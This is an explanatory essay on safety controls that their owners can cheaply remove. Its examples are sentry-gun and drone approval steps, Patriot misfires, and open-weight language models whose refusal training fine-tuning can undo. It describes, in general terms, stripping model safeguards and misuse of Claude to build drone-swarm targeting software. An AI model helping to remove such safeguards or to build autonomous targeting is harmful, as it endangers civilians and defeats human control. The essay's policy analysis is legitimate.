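# Safety controls that their holders can cheaply remove, from firing interlocks to refusal training

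## What makes a safety control removable

Safety controls are parts, settings or trained behaviours meant to prevent harm from a machine or computer program. Many are built into systems that their owners fully possess, and the owners can often remove them. A removable control is one that whoever possesses the system can disable for far less than the system cost to make. The term covers both hardware and software, from the guard on a factory press to the training that makes a chatbot decline a request.

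A robotic sentry gun is a turret that watches a stretch of ground through daylight and infrared cameras and can aim at whatever moves there. Such guns are rare, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2017 survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists three models. All three detect people chiefly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. At the time, their owners used them in a way that had the gun find a target and then wait for a human to decide. The gun waits because of an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until a set condition holds. An interlock that requires a human to authorise the action is an approval step. The supplier is the company that built the gun and its approval step, and the holder is the army that now possesses the gun and can alter it. How tightly the approval step binds the holder depends on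 the design. On the South Korean Super aEgis II, it is reportedly one of three modes that the holder can choose between.

The other example is an open-weight language model. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mainly of numbers called weights, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A typical one will decline to help someone make a poison because its supplier put it through refusal training, the late stage of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Nothing outside the model enforces the refusal; the tendency to refuse lies in the weights, which the holder can train further. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, has many legitimate uses, such as adapting a model to a language that the supplier neglected. It can also remove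 refusals, quickly and cheaply according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025). Some suppliers ship a separate filter with the weights to screen requests and answers, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable.

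Possession matters more here than any feature of the technology. A hosted model may have had the same refusal training as an open-weight one, but it runs on the supplier's computers and users never hold its weights, so the supplier is also the holder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights, because a supplier can stop offering the file but cannot recall the copies.

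Customers can override the safeguards of even a hosted model if the supplier lets them fine-tune it, as some suppliers do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Still, the supplier can watch how customers use the model and close an account.

### What people want from a control

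Safety controls serve several purposes, and people who argue about whether a control works often have different purposes in mind. A control can prevent accidents. It can deter deliberate misuse, or at least delay it. It can show who is responsible for harm, because someone has to act before the system will cause it. It can also reassure people who never operate the system but have to decide how much to worry about it, such as regulators or villagers who live in view of a border gun.

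Being easy to remove hardly makes a control worse at preventing accidents, because the holder wants it to work. The operator of a sentry gun does not want to shoot a farmer, and a school that runs a downloaded model for homework help does not want the model to explain explosives. The UK AI Security Institute considers add-on filters useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, even though a holder can easily disable them. Tse and colleagues agree, but they add that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without the holder intending it. A control therefore has to survive normal use even when nobody is trying to remove it.

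Deliberate misuse is a much harder test, because the person whom the control should stop also has the tools, time and privacy to work on it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) observes in *Class Breaks* that attackers, unlike floods and other natural disasters, adapt to the defences people build. If a control covers 99 of the 100 ways in which a system could cause harm, it prevents nearly all accidents, because they fall more or less at random across the hundred. Somebody who means harm will look for the one way it doesn't cover, or remove the whole control if that is easy.

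Such a control may still deter some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. The control therefore mostly stops people who are not trying very hard. Its value depends on how much of the harm those people would otherwise have done, which could well differ between, say, harassment and weapons.

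Marking responsibility works rather like the seal on an electricity meter. Anyone can break the seal, but an inspector can then see that someone tampered with the meter. This requires an inspector and some way to connect the broken seal with a person. For a gun, an army's chain of command may provide both. Open-weight models tend to pass through many hands in several countries, which Casper and colleagues argue makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. Tse and colleagues write that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, someone who changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly enough takes over the role of provider. They still treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question, and such a rule has little force against someone nobody can identify.

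Reassurance is the exception because it depends on what third parties believe about the control and can persist after the control is gone. A regulator who has watched a model refuse in a demonstration has learned how the supplier's copy behaves, but a misuser would run a different copy. Tse and colleagues warn that even the methods for evaluating safeguards can mislead expert reviewers into overestimating how durable those safeguards are. If the regulator then drops some other precaution, a weak control could leave people worse off than no control.

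### When a holder takes a control off

The economist Gary Becker worked out a way of thinking about offenders that carries over to holders. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, did without special theories of the criminal character and assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility is greater than what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. Offenders differ from everybody else, on this view, in the benefits and costs they face. For safety controls the idea reduces to a simple condition. A holder removes the control when

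*b* > *c* + *p* × *F*

Here *b* is how much more the system is worth to the holder without the control. The cost of removal, *c*, includes money, time, skill and any damage to the system's performance. The probability that someone catches and penalizes the holder is *p*, and *F* is the size of the penalty. *b*, *c* and *F* must be in the same units, and dollars are the easiest to use.

Suppose removing a control is worth $1,000 to its holder, costs $200, and carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected cost is $200 + 0.01 × $50,000, or $700, so the holder removes the control. Doubling the chance of getting caught raises the expected cost to $1,200, so the holder keeps it. Doubling the fine would have the same effect in this calculation, but probably not in practice. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US National Institute of Justice, reports that the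 certainty of getting caught deters far more than the punishment does. The calculation also assumes a holder who is indifferent to risk and knows all four numbers, which few holders do. It helps identify which factors matter, but it shouldn't be relied on to predict a particular person's behaviour.

Once an open-weight model is released, the supplier cannot observe what holders do with it or trace a particular misuse to its source, so *p* is close to zero and the penalty term is negligible almost regardless of *F*. The cost *c* is also small for many models, although the largest take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, as Tse and colleagues point out. For most holders *b* is zero or less, because they have no use for a model that answers harmful requests or would rather it didn't. A low rate of removal may therefore show that the control is strong, or only that few holders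 want it gone.

For a gun, *b* might be a faster shot or a smaller crew, and it can change suddenly if a war starts. If the approval step is a setting, *c* is close to zero. *p* and *F* depend on whether any law or superior forbids the change. SIPRI records that lawyers disagreed about whether using a sentry gun in fully autonomous mode would be lawful.

The condition also shows why a removable control can still be worth having. Removability depends on how *c* compares with what the system cost to make, whereas the holder compares *c* with *b*. The most expensive AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A control that took a million dollars to strip from such a model would be removable by definition, but it would stop every holder who valued removal at less than that. Tamper resistance is how much effort a holder must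 spend before a control stops working. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is therefore to make removal sufficiently onerous.

### What copying does to the numbers

So far the condition treats each holder separately. That is roughly right for guns, but it misses the most important point for models, that one holder can remove the control and give the modified model to all the others.

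Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 10,000 holders and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of removing the control. If the system is a gun that needs human approval to fire, we would expect 10,000 × 0.001, or 10, guns to lose the approval step and about 9,990 to keep it. Even ten may be too many, but the danger is proportional to the number of holders who remove the step, and halving the chance of removal halves the expected number of guns without it.

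If the system is a model whose altered copy can be shared, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one altered copy exists. Each holder has a 0.999 chance of leaving the control alone, so the chance that all 10,000 do is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. The chance of at least one altered copy is therefore above 99.99%. Halving each holder's chance of removal, to 0.05%, only lowers this to about 99.3%. Getting it below 1% would require reducing each holder's chance to roughly one in a million.

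In practice, a model can have far more than 10,000 holders. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. One organisation may download the same file many times, so there may be fewer holders than downloads. But if there were 3 million separate holders and only one in a million was inclined to remove the refusals, the chance of at least one altered copy would be about 95%.

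Before an altered copy of a model can do harm, somebody has to share it, and others have to find it and have the hardware to run it. Hosting platforms can take altered models down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Hardware is also an obstacle, at least for the largest models.

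Sharing does change *c*. The first person to remove the control has to do all the work, and everyone afterwards only has to download the result. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who never modify weights up to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that the groups interact, since a professional team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model for ordinary users to run unmodified. A safeguard that nearly every holder lacks the skill to remove may therefore protect against very few of them, so tamper resistance has to hold against the most capable holder who is willing to share.

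Suppliers of music and films ran into this problem a generation earlier. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a Microsoft paper from the early years of file-sharing, Biddle, England and colleagues assumed that some users would overcome any copy protection and that the content would then spread to everyone who wanted it. They called a protection scheme weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that a break on one device would work on every device of its class. Open-weight models are less protected than the films were, because their suppliers release the weights without copy protection, so anyone can copy them.

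Guns are partly exposed to this too. Schneier compares mechanical door locks, which a burglar must defeat one at a time, with electronic hotel locks, where one design flaw can yield a card that opens every door. Whoever finds the flaw can give unskilled people the means to exploit it. An approval step that exists only in software could fail in the same way. The assumption that holders act independently would then no longer hold, and the 0.1% would rise for all 10,000 of them at once. Each would still have to change their own gun, and somebody without a gun would gain nothing from knowing how.

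## Sentry guns and air defences whose approval step is a setting

In 2010, the South Korean company DoDAAM finished developing the Super aEgis II, a turret that usually carries a 12.7 mm machine gun. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists its range for detecting a person as 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. The turret can reportedly also sense explosives under clothing, and it has a speech system for questioning and warning the people it detects. According to SIPRI, DoDAAM has reportedly exported it to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it protects air bases and other infrastructure.

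When the approval step is on, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot. The password can stop an unauthorised guard from firing, but it can't restrain the army that owns the gun, because the army has the password. With a nuclear weapon, the code can stay with someone other than the people who have the weapon.

A DoDAAM engineer told Simon Parkin, reporting for the BBC in 2015, that the gun's first version fired automatically and that customers asked for safeguards because they worried about mistakes. SIPRI, drawing on Parkin's article, describes three modes in the revised gun. In one, the gun waits for approval before firing. In another, it fires by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. In the third, it fires with nobody supervising in real time. DoDAAM said that all the users at the time had chosen the approval mode.

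DoDAAM added an approval step to the Super aEgis II but kept the gun's automatic firing mode. StrategyPage (2020), a military affairs website, reports that DoDAAM can modify most of the gun's safety features at a customer's request, so that software both detects a target and controls the firing. It also reports that DoDAAM and the South Korean military tested the autonomous mode extensively, and that people have entered the prohibited zones around exported guns a few times. It is unclear whether a Super aEgis II has ever shot anyone in automatic mode.

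The two accounts differ on whether the holder can remove the approval step without the supplier. If the holder can choose a mode, as SIPRI's description suggests, the change costs almost nothing. If the holder has to ask DoDAAM, the company learns of the change and could charge for it or refuse. Neither the cost nor the amount of testing or retraining an army would want first is public. Judging from the design, the cost is probably small compared with that of developing the gun, since the automatic mode already exists.

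### Why buyers wanted the approval step

If DoDAAM's account is right, it offered the Super aEgis II without an approval step and the buyers asked for one, rather than having it imposed on them by a supplier or regulator. In the condition for removal, *b* was negative for these buyers, because the gun was worth less to them without the step.

Part of the reason is that a sentry gun's operator has plenty of time. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres a second takes about 33 minutes to cover 3 km, and even a runner at four times that speed takes more than 8 minutes, so spending ten seconds looking at the screen makes very little difference. Without the approval step, a gun that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could easily shoot one of the air base's own workers, and the base's owner would have to answer for it.

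This is decent but limited evidence that a removable control can last when it serves the holder's interest. The claim about how customers set their guns comes from the company that sells them, and it describes the situation before SIPRI published its survey in 2017. The guns also still had an automatic mode when customers bought them. Perhaps the buyers wanted that option for a war, or perhaps DoDAAM kept it to attract other customers.

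Buyers' reason for wanting the safeguard could also weaken. They feared the gun would make mistakes, and DoDAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. If buyers trusted that software, rightly or not, they would have less reason to keep a person in charge of firing. A war could have the same effect by making a slow response more dangerous to the army and a wrongful shooting less damaging to it. If the army then turned off the approval step, civilians would lose its protection just when they might be fleeing through the area the gun covers. They have no say in the mode, and the approval step protects them only as long as the holder wants to avoid shooting them.

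It can be hard for outsiders to establish whether a sentry gun has an automatic mode, as with Samsung's SGR-A1, an earlier South Korean model. According to SIPRI, the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control, questioned the intruder and decided whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needed an operator and a commander. Yet Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considers it reliably reported that the SGR-A1 could select and fire at targets by itself while a human supervised. Its evidence includes a 2007 interview that Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team behind the gun, gave to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

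Both descriptions might be accurate for different versions, or the army might have received an automatic mode and never used it; the public evidence doesn't settle the question. South Korea tried the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by the time of SIPRI's survey. A record of humans approving every shot would not have ruled out an automatic mode, because a gun that cannot fire automatically looks the same to an observer as one whose owner has chosen not to let it. A foreign government trying to verify a promise about sentry guns would need to examine the software, then trust the owner not to change it after the inspectors left.

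### Bullfrog and the price of waiting

Operators have much less time to react to drones than to people on foot. Bullfrog, a turret from the US company Allen Control Systems, aims a machine gun at drones. In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose it for L-MADIS, an air defence system carried on two light all-terrain vehicles. Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026) puts the initial value of the prototype contract at about $6.2 million. The US Army and Navy already use the turret, according to a company statement reported in Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*.

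Much of Bullfrog's appeal is financial. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) compares Iranian Shahed drones, at around $35,000 each, with interceptor missiles that can cost about $4 million. Allen Control Systems claims that Bullfrog can destroy a drone for as little as $10.

The software in Allen Control Systems' gun turret finds, identifies and tracks a target. An operator then approves the shot by pressing a button, according to Mathews (2025) in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*. The company told Mathews that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because it automated only the aiming and humans remained in full control.

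If a group of drones approaches at 50 metres a second, it crosses the 800-metre effective range of the version with the M240 machine gun in 16 seconds. An operator who needs three seconds to check each drone has time to approve five, so a sixth gets through even if the gun never misses and takes no time to aim. The operator could approve the whole group at once, but would then check each target less carefully. These speeds and reaction times are illustrative, but they show why *b* can be large for a gun that shoots at drones and negative for one that guards a fence.

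Public accounts don't make clear how firmly the approval step is built in. TechSpot reports that an operator must order Bullfrog to fire, and quotes a company representative as saying that the system has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets", including people. But Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls it fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which normally means that the weapon can fire without approval unless the operator stops it.

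Sengupta may have been using the phrase loosely, or the export version may work differently. Yet even by the company's own description, the protection is in software, and the gun already handles every step before the trigger. Making the present system fire by itself would then take very little new engineering. The company has not made public how much the change would cost or whether a customer could make it alone. Jeans reported for Reuters that each turret costs around $350,000, so a change confined to software could well cost much less than the gun.

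The turret may also be used against targets other than drones. TechSpot describes company footage of it switching from air to ground targets, and Jeans mentions possible use as a stationary sentry on the US-Mexico border or around military bases. On a border there would usually be time for approval, but an army that had switched off the approval step to cope with drones would have to remember to switch it back on.

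Armed forces have long adjusted human control to the time available. SIPRI examined 17 models of active protection system, which shoot down missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, and found that the designers of all 17 had left out human approval. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away, and no operator could approve an interception that quickly. Some systems have other interlocks. Israel's Trophy, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with the remote operator.

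Warship crews have more choice. The US Navy's Aegis system has a fully automatic mode, which the Navy reserves for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for close defence, fires only at objects heading for the ship within a set range of speeds, and its crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. These systems mostly shoot at incoming weapons in places with few bystanders, so automatic fire is easier to justify than it would be for a gun facing a village or a drone that attacks without approval.

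### Patriot, where the operators approved the mistake

An approval step can also prevent very little even when it is switched on. Patriot is a US missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can make it wait for their approval or let it fire automatically under their supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

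The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was coming for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board blamed a combination of factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew's training had focused on generic threats and prepared them poorly for false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor view of what else was in the air. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system tracked it as a ballistic missile.

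In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers expected. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

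Trusting the system was so risky because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. Suppose it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and correctly detected all nine real ones. It would produce about four false alarms, so roughly 31% of its alarms would be false. With one mistake per 1,000 flights, there would be 41 false alarms, or 82% of all alarms. Even if an operator had learned that the system was right about friendly aircraft more than 99.9% of the time, most of its alarms could still be false.

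If *r* is the share of false alarms that operators reject, the number of wrongful firings that they approve is

false alarms × (1 − *r*)

An operator who approves everything has an *r* of zero, so the approval step causes delay without preventing any mistakes. To raise *r*, operators need time, training and some information that does not come from the same software. The Tornado's crew died even though the approval step was still in place, partly because the operators had too little of all three.

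More human judgement does not always help, though. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to reports that SIPRI cites, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing and signalling on a civilian frequency, but the officers were under stress and expected an attack, and mistook it for a descending fighter. Counting the systems that have an approval step would not reveal whether operators trust a wrong classification, as the Patriot crew did, or misread correct information, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

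TechSpot probably goes too far in making a similar criticism of Bullfrog, that a final button press means little when AI has selected, tracked and recommended the target. An operator who can see a clear picture of a drone and has a few seconds to refuse may catch some errors. We cannot infer how many from the company's assurance that a human gives the order. Finding out would require experiments with realistic false alarms.

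### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on these weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Because the definition is based on capability, a sentry gun with an automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even if its owner never uses that mode.

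The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require an approval step. A commander might exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on an automatic defence, without approving each shot. Bullfrog would comfortably meet the standard if an operator approved every shot, but it might also meet it with the approval step off, depending on the target and the circumstances.

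Certain autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode designed for autonomous operation, so a supplier cannot avoid the review by shipping a gun with its automatic mode switched off. Supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are also exempt, provided that they select equipment and not people as targets. A Bullfrog that defended its own crewed vehicle from drones in a supervised mode could plausibly qualify, but it would not if it selected people as targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is when a commander is most likely to want the faster mode.

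The directive calls for safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or interference by unauthorised parties could cause. These measures mainly protect against outsiders, such as an enemy who captures or hacks the gun. An army that changes the mode through its own chain of command is not an unauthorised party. The directive can still restrain that army through orders, reviews and discipline, so *p* and *F* may be considerable for an officer who breaks the rules, but they matter much less if the department itself decides to change the rules.

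The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, that the revision is valid for up to ten years, so in late 2026 it had as many as six years left. TechSpot's report on the Marine Corps contract still described the directive's requirement for human judgement as Pentagon policy.

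Foreign armies do not have to follow it. Sengupta reports that Allen Control Systems has sold Bullfrog to the armed forces of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. How they may use Bullfrog's approval step depends on their own rules and any conditions of the sale.

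## Attack drones in Ukraine that fly without the approval step

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has to follow Directive 3000.09, and jamming gives both a reason to drop the approval step. The owner of a sentry gun lacks that reason because the gun stays on ground the owner holds, while an attack drone flies towards an enemy who tries to jam its radio link with noise. Once the link fails, the operator can neither see the drone's camera feed nor send a command, so a drone that has to wait for approval never attacks. If an attack drone shut down on losing contact, as Trophy reportedly does on unmanned vehicles, anyone with a strong enough jammer could switch it off.

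Jamming raises *b* in the condition for removal. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone destroys its target on 80% of flights with an operator in control throughout, and on 50% with software alone. Without jamming, the army would do better to keep the operator. If jamming breaks the link on 70% of flights, and those drones achieve nothing, the operator's success rate falls to 0.3 × 80%, or 24%, while the software's stays at 50%. The army then needs about 4.2 drones per target with the approval step and 2 without it, so it would gain from the software even if that doubled the price of each drone. If the software cost nothing, the two methods would break even when the link survived 62.5% of flights.

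The calculation counts only hits on the intended target. It leaves out anyone killed when a flight goes wrong, and an army considers those deaths only as far as it wants to or has to.

### What the operator still decides

An army can keep some human approval despite jamming. The operator can approve a particular vehicle as the target while the link still works, then leave the software to steer the drone over the last stretch. Once the link is lost, however, the operator can't call off the attack. A drone that loses its link one kilometre from the target and flies at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to arrive, long enough for somebody on foot to walk 60 metres towards the vehicle.

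If the link is likely to fail before the target comes into view, the operator has to decide earlier and with less information. The operator can choose a place and a kind of object, such as the fuel tanks at a particular petrol station, and let the software find one. Or the operator can choose only an area and have the software attack whatever it recognises there. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) that a landmine is already autonomous, in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Unlike a mine, though, a drone can search a whole district.

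A human decides something in all these cases, but the earlier they decide before the strike, the less specific the decision is. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once jamming begins, the operators' liability can depend only on what they entered before launch. They may have specified a category of target without ever seeing the one the drone hits.

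### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed a test in which operators had chosen only the area to attack. New Scientist reported it in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to a retelling by Tom's Hardware, a technology site, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 with a "Terminator Mode" switched on. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones checked the area afterwards, and the team concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

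The public evidence for this is thin and comes from a man who makes drones and could benefit from a reputation for lethal ones. According to AI Directory, a site that summarises AI news, the team inferred the killings from bodies that the piloted drones found later. The inference is reasonable, but in a heavily contested area the soldiers might have died earlier or from something else. Small Wars Journal treats the account as unconfirmed. The published versions also leave out how many of the ten drones hit anything and what the software would have done if it had detected a medic or a farmer. If it attacked everything it recognised, as Kokhanovskyy's words suggest, the choice of area was the only precaution.

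The mode's name implies that the drones had at least one other mode, so the approval step was probably a setting, as on the Super aEgis II. Switching it off would have taken almost no effort.

A UN panel of experts on Libya made an earlier, weaker claim of this kind in 2021, when it described Turkish-made drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the panel's report left it unclear whether those drones had killed anyone.

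### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. The fragments killed a 19-year-old woman and two men in their forties, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine regards them as the first civilians killed by a Russian drone with experimental autonomous targeting. Both articles draw on a New York Times investigation.

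Investigators recovered the drone's computer from the wreckage. It was a commercial product, unavailable from shops in Russia but obtainable through resale, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the recognition software was unencrypted, so investigators could read the code that specified what the drone looked for. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone flew without any link to an operator, and that its operators had programmed it to destroy the station's propane tanks. The investigators also examined wreckage from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets software select the final target, according to the Norwegian site Tu.no in *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

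The deaths, the computer and the readable code are documented. Officials of a country at war with the drone's owner are the main source for the inference that the software was selecting a particular object on this flight. A drone without a radio link could instead fly to preset coordinates, so the inference depends heavily on the recognition code, but given that code it looks fairly strong.

An approval step may not have saved the three people. They died because the drone failed to clear a building, and there is no public evidence that the software mistook them for a target. A pilot with a working link might have steered over the wall or broken off the attack. But if a pilot had approved the tanks as a target and then lost the link, the drone could still have hit the same wall. The strike is good evidence that Russia flies drones over a city when nobody can intervene, but it is little help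 in estimating how often the drones' software picks the wrong object.

The Help Net Security opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) notes that the drone could operate without parts for remote piloting. If it had no such parts, there was no approval step to remove, because the builders had never included one.

A separate Russian project planned to leave out the approval step for a whole swarm of drones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six cases involving software for conventional weapons, two of them in Russia. In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance group used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of explosive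 drones.

The drones' onboard model could select targets, with "person" as one possible class, and order the detonation without human involvement, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The developers had also trained software on captured battlefield footage to classify what it detected as friendly or enemy, with Russian systems listed as friendly. As described, the software had no category for civilians.

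Anthropic could see what the developers were trying to build, but not whether it worked in the field. The developers said that Russian state bodies, including the Defence Ministry, were paying for the project, which Anthropic could not verify. Their work on the swarm began in mid-May 2026, less than two months before the Zaporizhzhia strike, but no published evidence connects the two. Anthropic blocked the accounts, which it could do because the developers were using a hosted model.

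### The price of autonomy and the case for keeping a person

The published accounts of these drones give no price for adding autonomy. The Zaporizhzhia computer was an off-the-shelf product, and copying software onto another drone costs almost nothing, so most of the expense is probably in developing and testing the software. For an army that buys drones by the thousand, that expense is small per drone. Development may also be getting cheaper. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that AI models a year earlier would not have been as good at optimising a drone's software.

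Even so, some people who build or use these weapons say they keep a human involved. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools, with a human picking the target and starting the attack. Kokhanovskyy himself is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires a human at the last step, although Small Wars Journal adds "for now". Human approval is more practical and more useful for interceptors than it was in the test near Bakhmut, because an interceptor is likely to work over its own side's territory, where the radio link is more likely to hold and a mistake could bring down a friendly aircraft.

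France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons for its own forces but permits partially autonomous ones under what it calls a commander's "appropriate control", a looser standard than an approval step. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, a senior official in the French defence ministry's AI agency, told AFP that the scope of this control depends on the system and the circumstances. He also expects autonomy to reach the battlefield very quickly. The same AFP article, carried by Gulf News, quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warning that the most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

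Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human approval by citing a case in which it failed. In August 2009, his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that software that flagged contradictions between those reports might have changed the outcome. Autonomous weapons may also work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat on the ground, though, soldiers have to infer other people's intentions, and Ramos thinks pattern-matching software cannot do this, however much data it has. A sceptic could reply that the human judgement in this story was wrong and that software only has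 to do better on average. The story is more convincing as an argument about responsibility. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision had been his own, and nobody can do the same when a drone's software makes the decision.

A human can also be present but decide very little, as the Patriot crews showed. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, with AI increasingly generating targets. At that rate, they engaged one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared the work, but de Roucy-Rochegonde is right to ask what kind of supervision would keep them from approving the software's recommendations without scrutiny, since a rule that required only a human signature would not.

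### A binding rule and a setting that inspectors cannot watch

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in August 2026 that machines targeting humans autonomously would cross a moral red line. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills someone unforeseeably after the link fails is unlikely to face prosecution. That makes *p* in the condition for removal close to zero for anyone who drops the approval step. The proposed remedy is a treaty with enforceable obligations for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons.

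Opponents can answer that the law already covers this. Some lawyers hold that operators who deploy a drone remain responsible for what it does and for the precautions they took beforehand. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Opponents can also cite military need. Under heavy jamming, an army that kept the approval step while its enemy dropped it could need twice as many drones to destroy the same number of targets. Help Net Security's article takes a middle position. It predicts that responsible governments will use autonomous weapons to protect soldiers and defend airspace, and argues that the red line should be drawn at attacks on civilians.

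The harder objection is that inspectors can't reliably verify the setting. As with sentry guns, the owner can change it once they have left, and they can't count on finding out later. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when a flight is jammed, it becomes impossible to verify what the drone detected or attacked, even after the strike.

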